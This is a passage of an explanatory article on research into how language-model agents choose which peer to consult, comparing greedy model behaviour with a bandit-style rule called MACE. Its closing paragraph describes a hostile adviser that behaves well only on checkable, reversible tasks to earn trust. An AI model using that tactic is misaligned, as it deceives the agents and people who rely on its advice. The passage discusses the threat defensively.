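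Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer, often the worse one, within the first few questions and send it nearly all the rest. A short record is poor evidence when peers are this close. If the agent tries each peer once and only one succeeds, that peer is the worse of the two 40% of the time. Even after each peer has answered 25 questions, the worse one would have the better record about one time in five.

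A standard rule from statistics did better. It scores each peer optimistically, adding a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience with that peer, and picks the peer with the highest score. A neglected peer therefore gets another chance.

Choi and colleagues then built a version of this rule for teams, called MACE, which also accounts for how much a peer's answer differs from the agent's own and from everyone else's. In one test, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held a different passage, and only two passages were relevant to the question. Agents told to balance trying new peers with using good ones did worse than agents that chose peers at random, and MACE did better than both. In a team of different models answering GPQA questions, GPT-5 was given the same instruction and consulted the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 exchanges.

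MACE learns from a score based on whether the agent's answer was right and whether it improved, so it needs an answer key or a reliable check while it is learning. What it learned stayed useful after the scoring stopped, including on a second set of questions. Choi and colleagues measured performance and the quality of peer choices, so their results don't show whether MACE reduced harmful revisions or increased beneficial ones.

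To learn how reliable an unfamiliar peer is, an agent has to accept some bad advice. The loss formula suggests doing this on reversible tasks where the agent can check the result and a mistake does little harm. But a hostile adviser could give good advice only on those tasks. A good record on them can justify asking the peer more often, but the agent should still check the peer's advice before taking an irreversible action.
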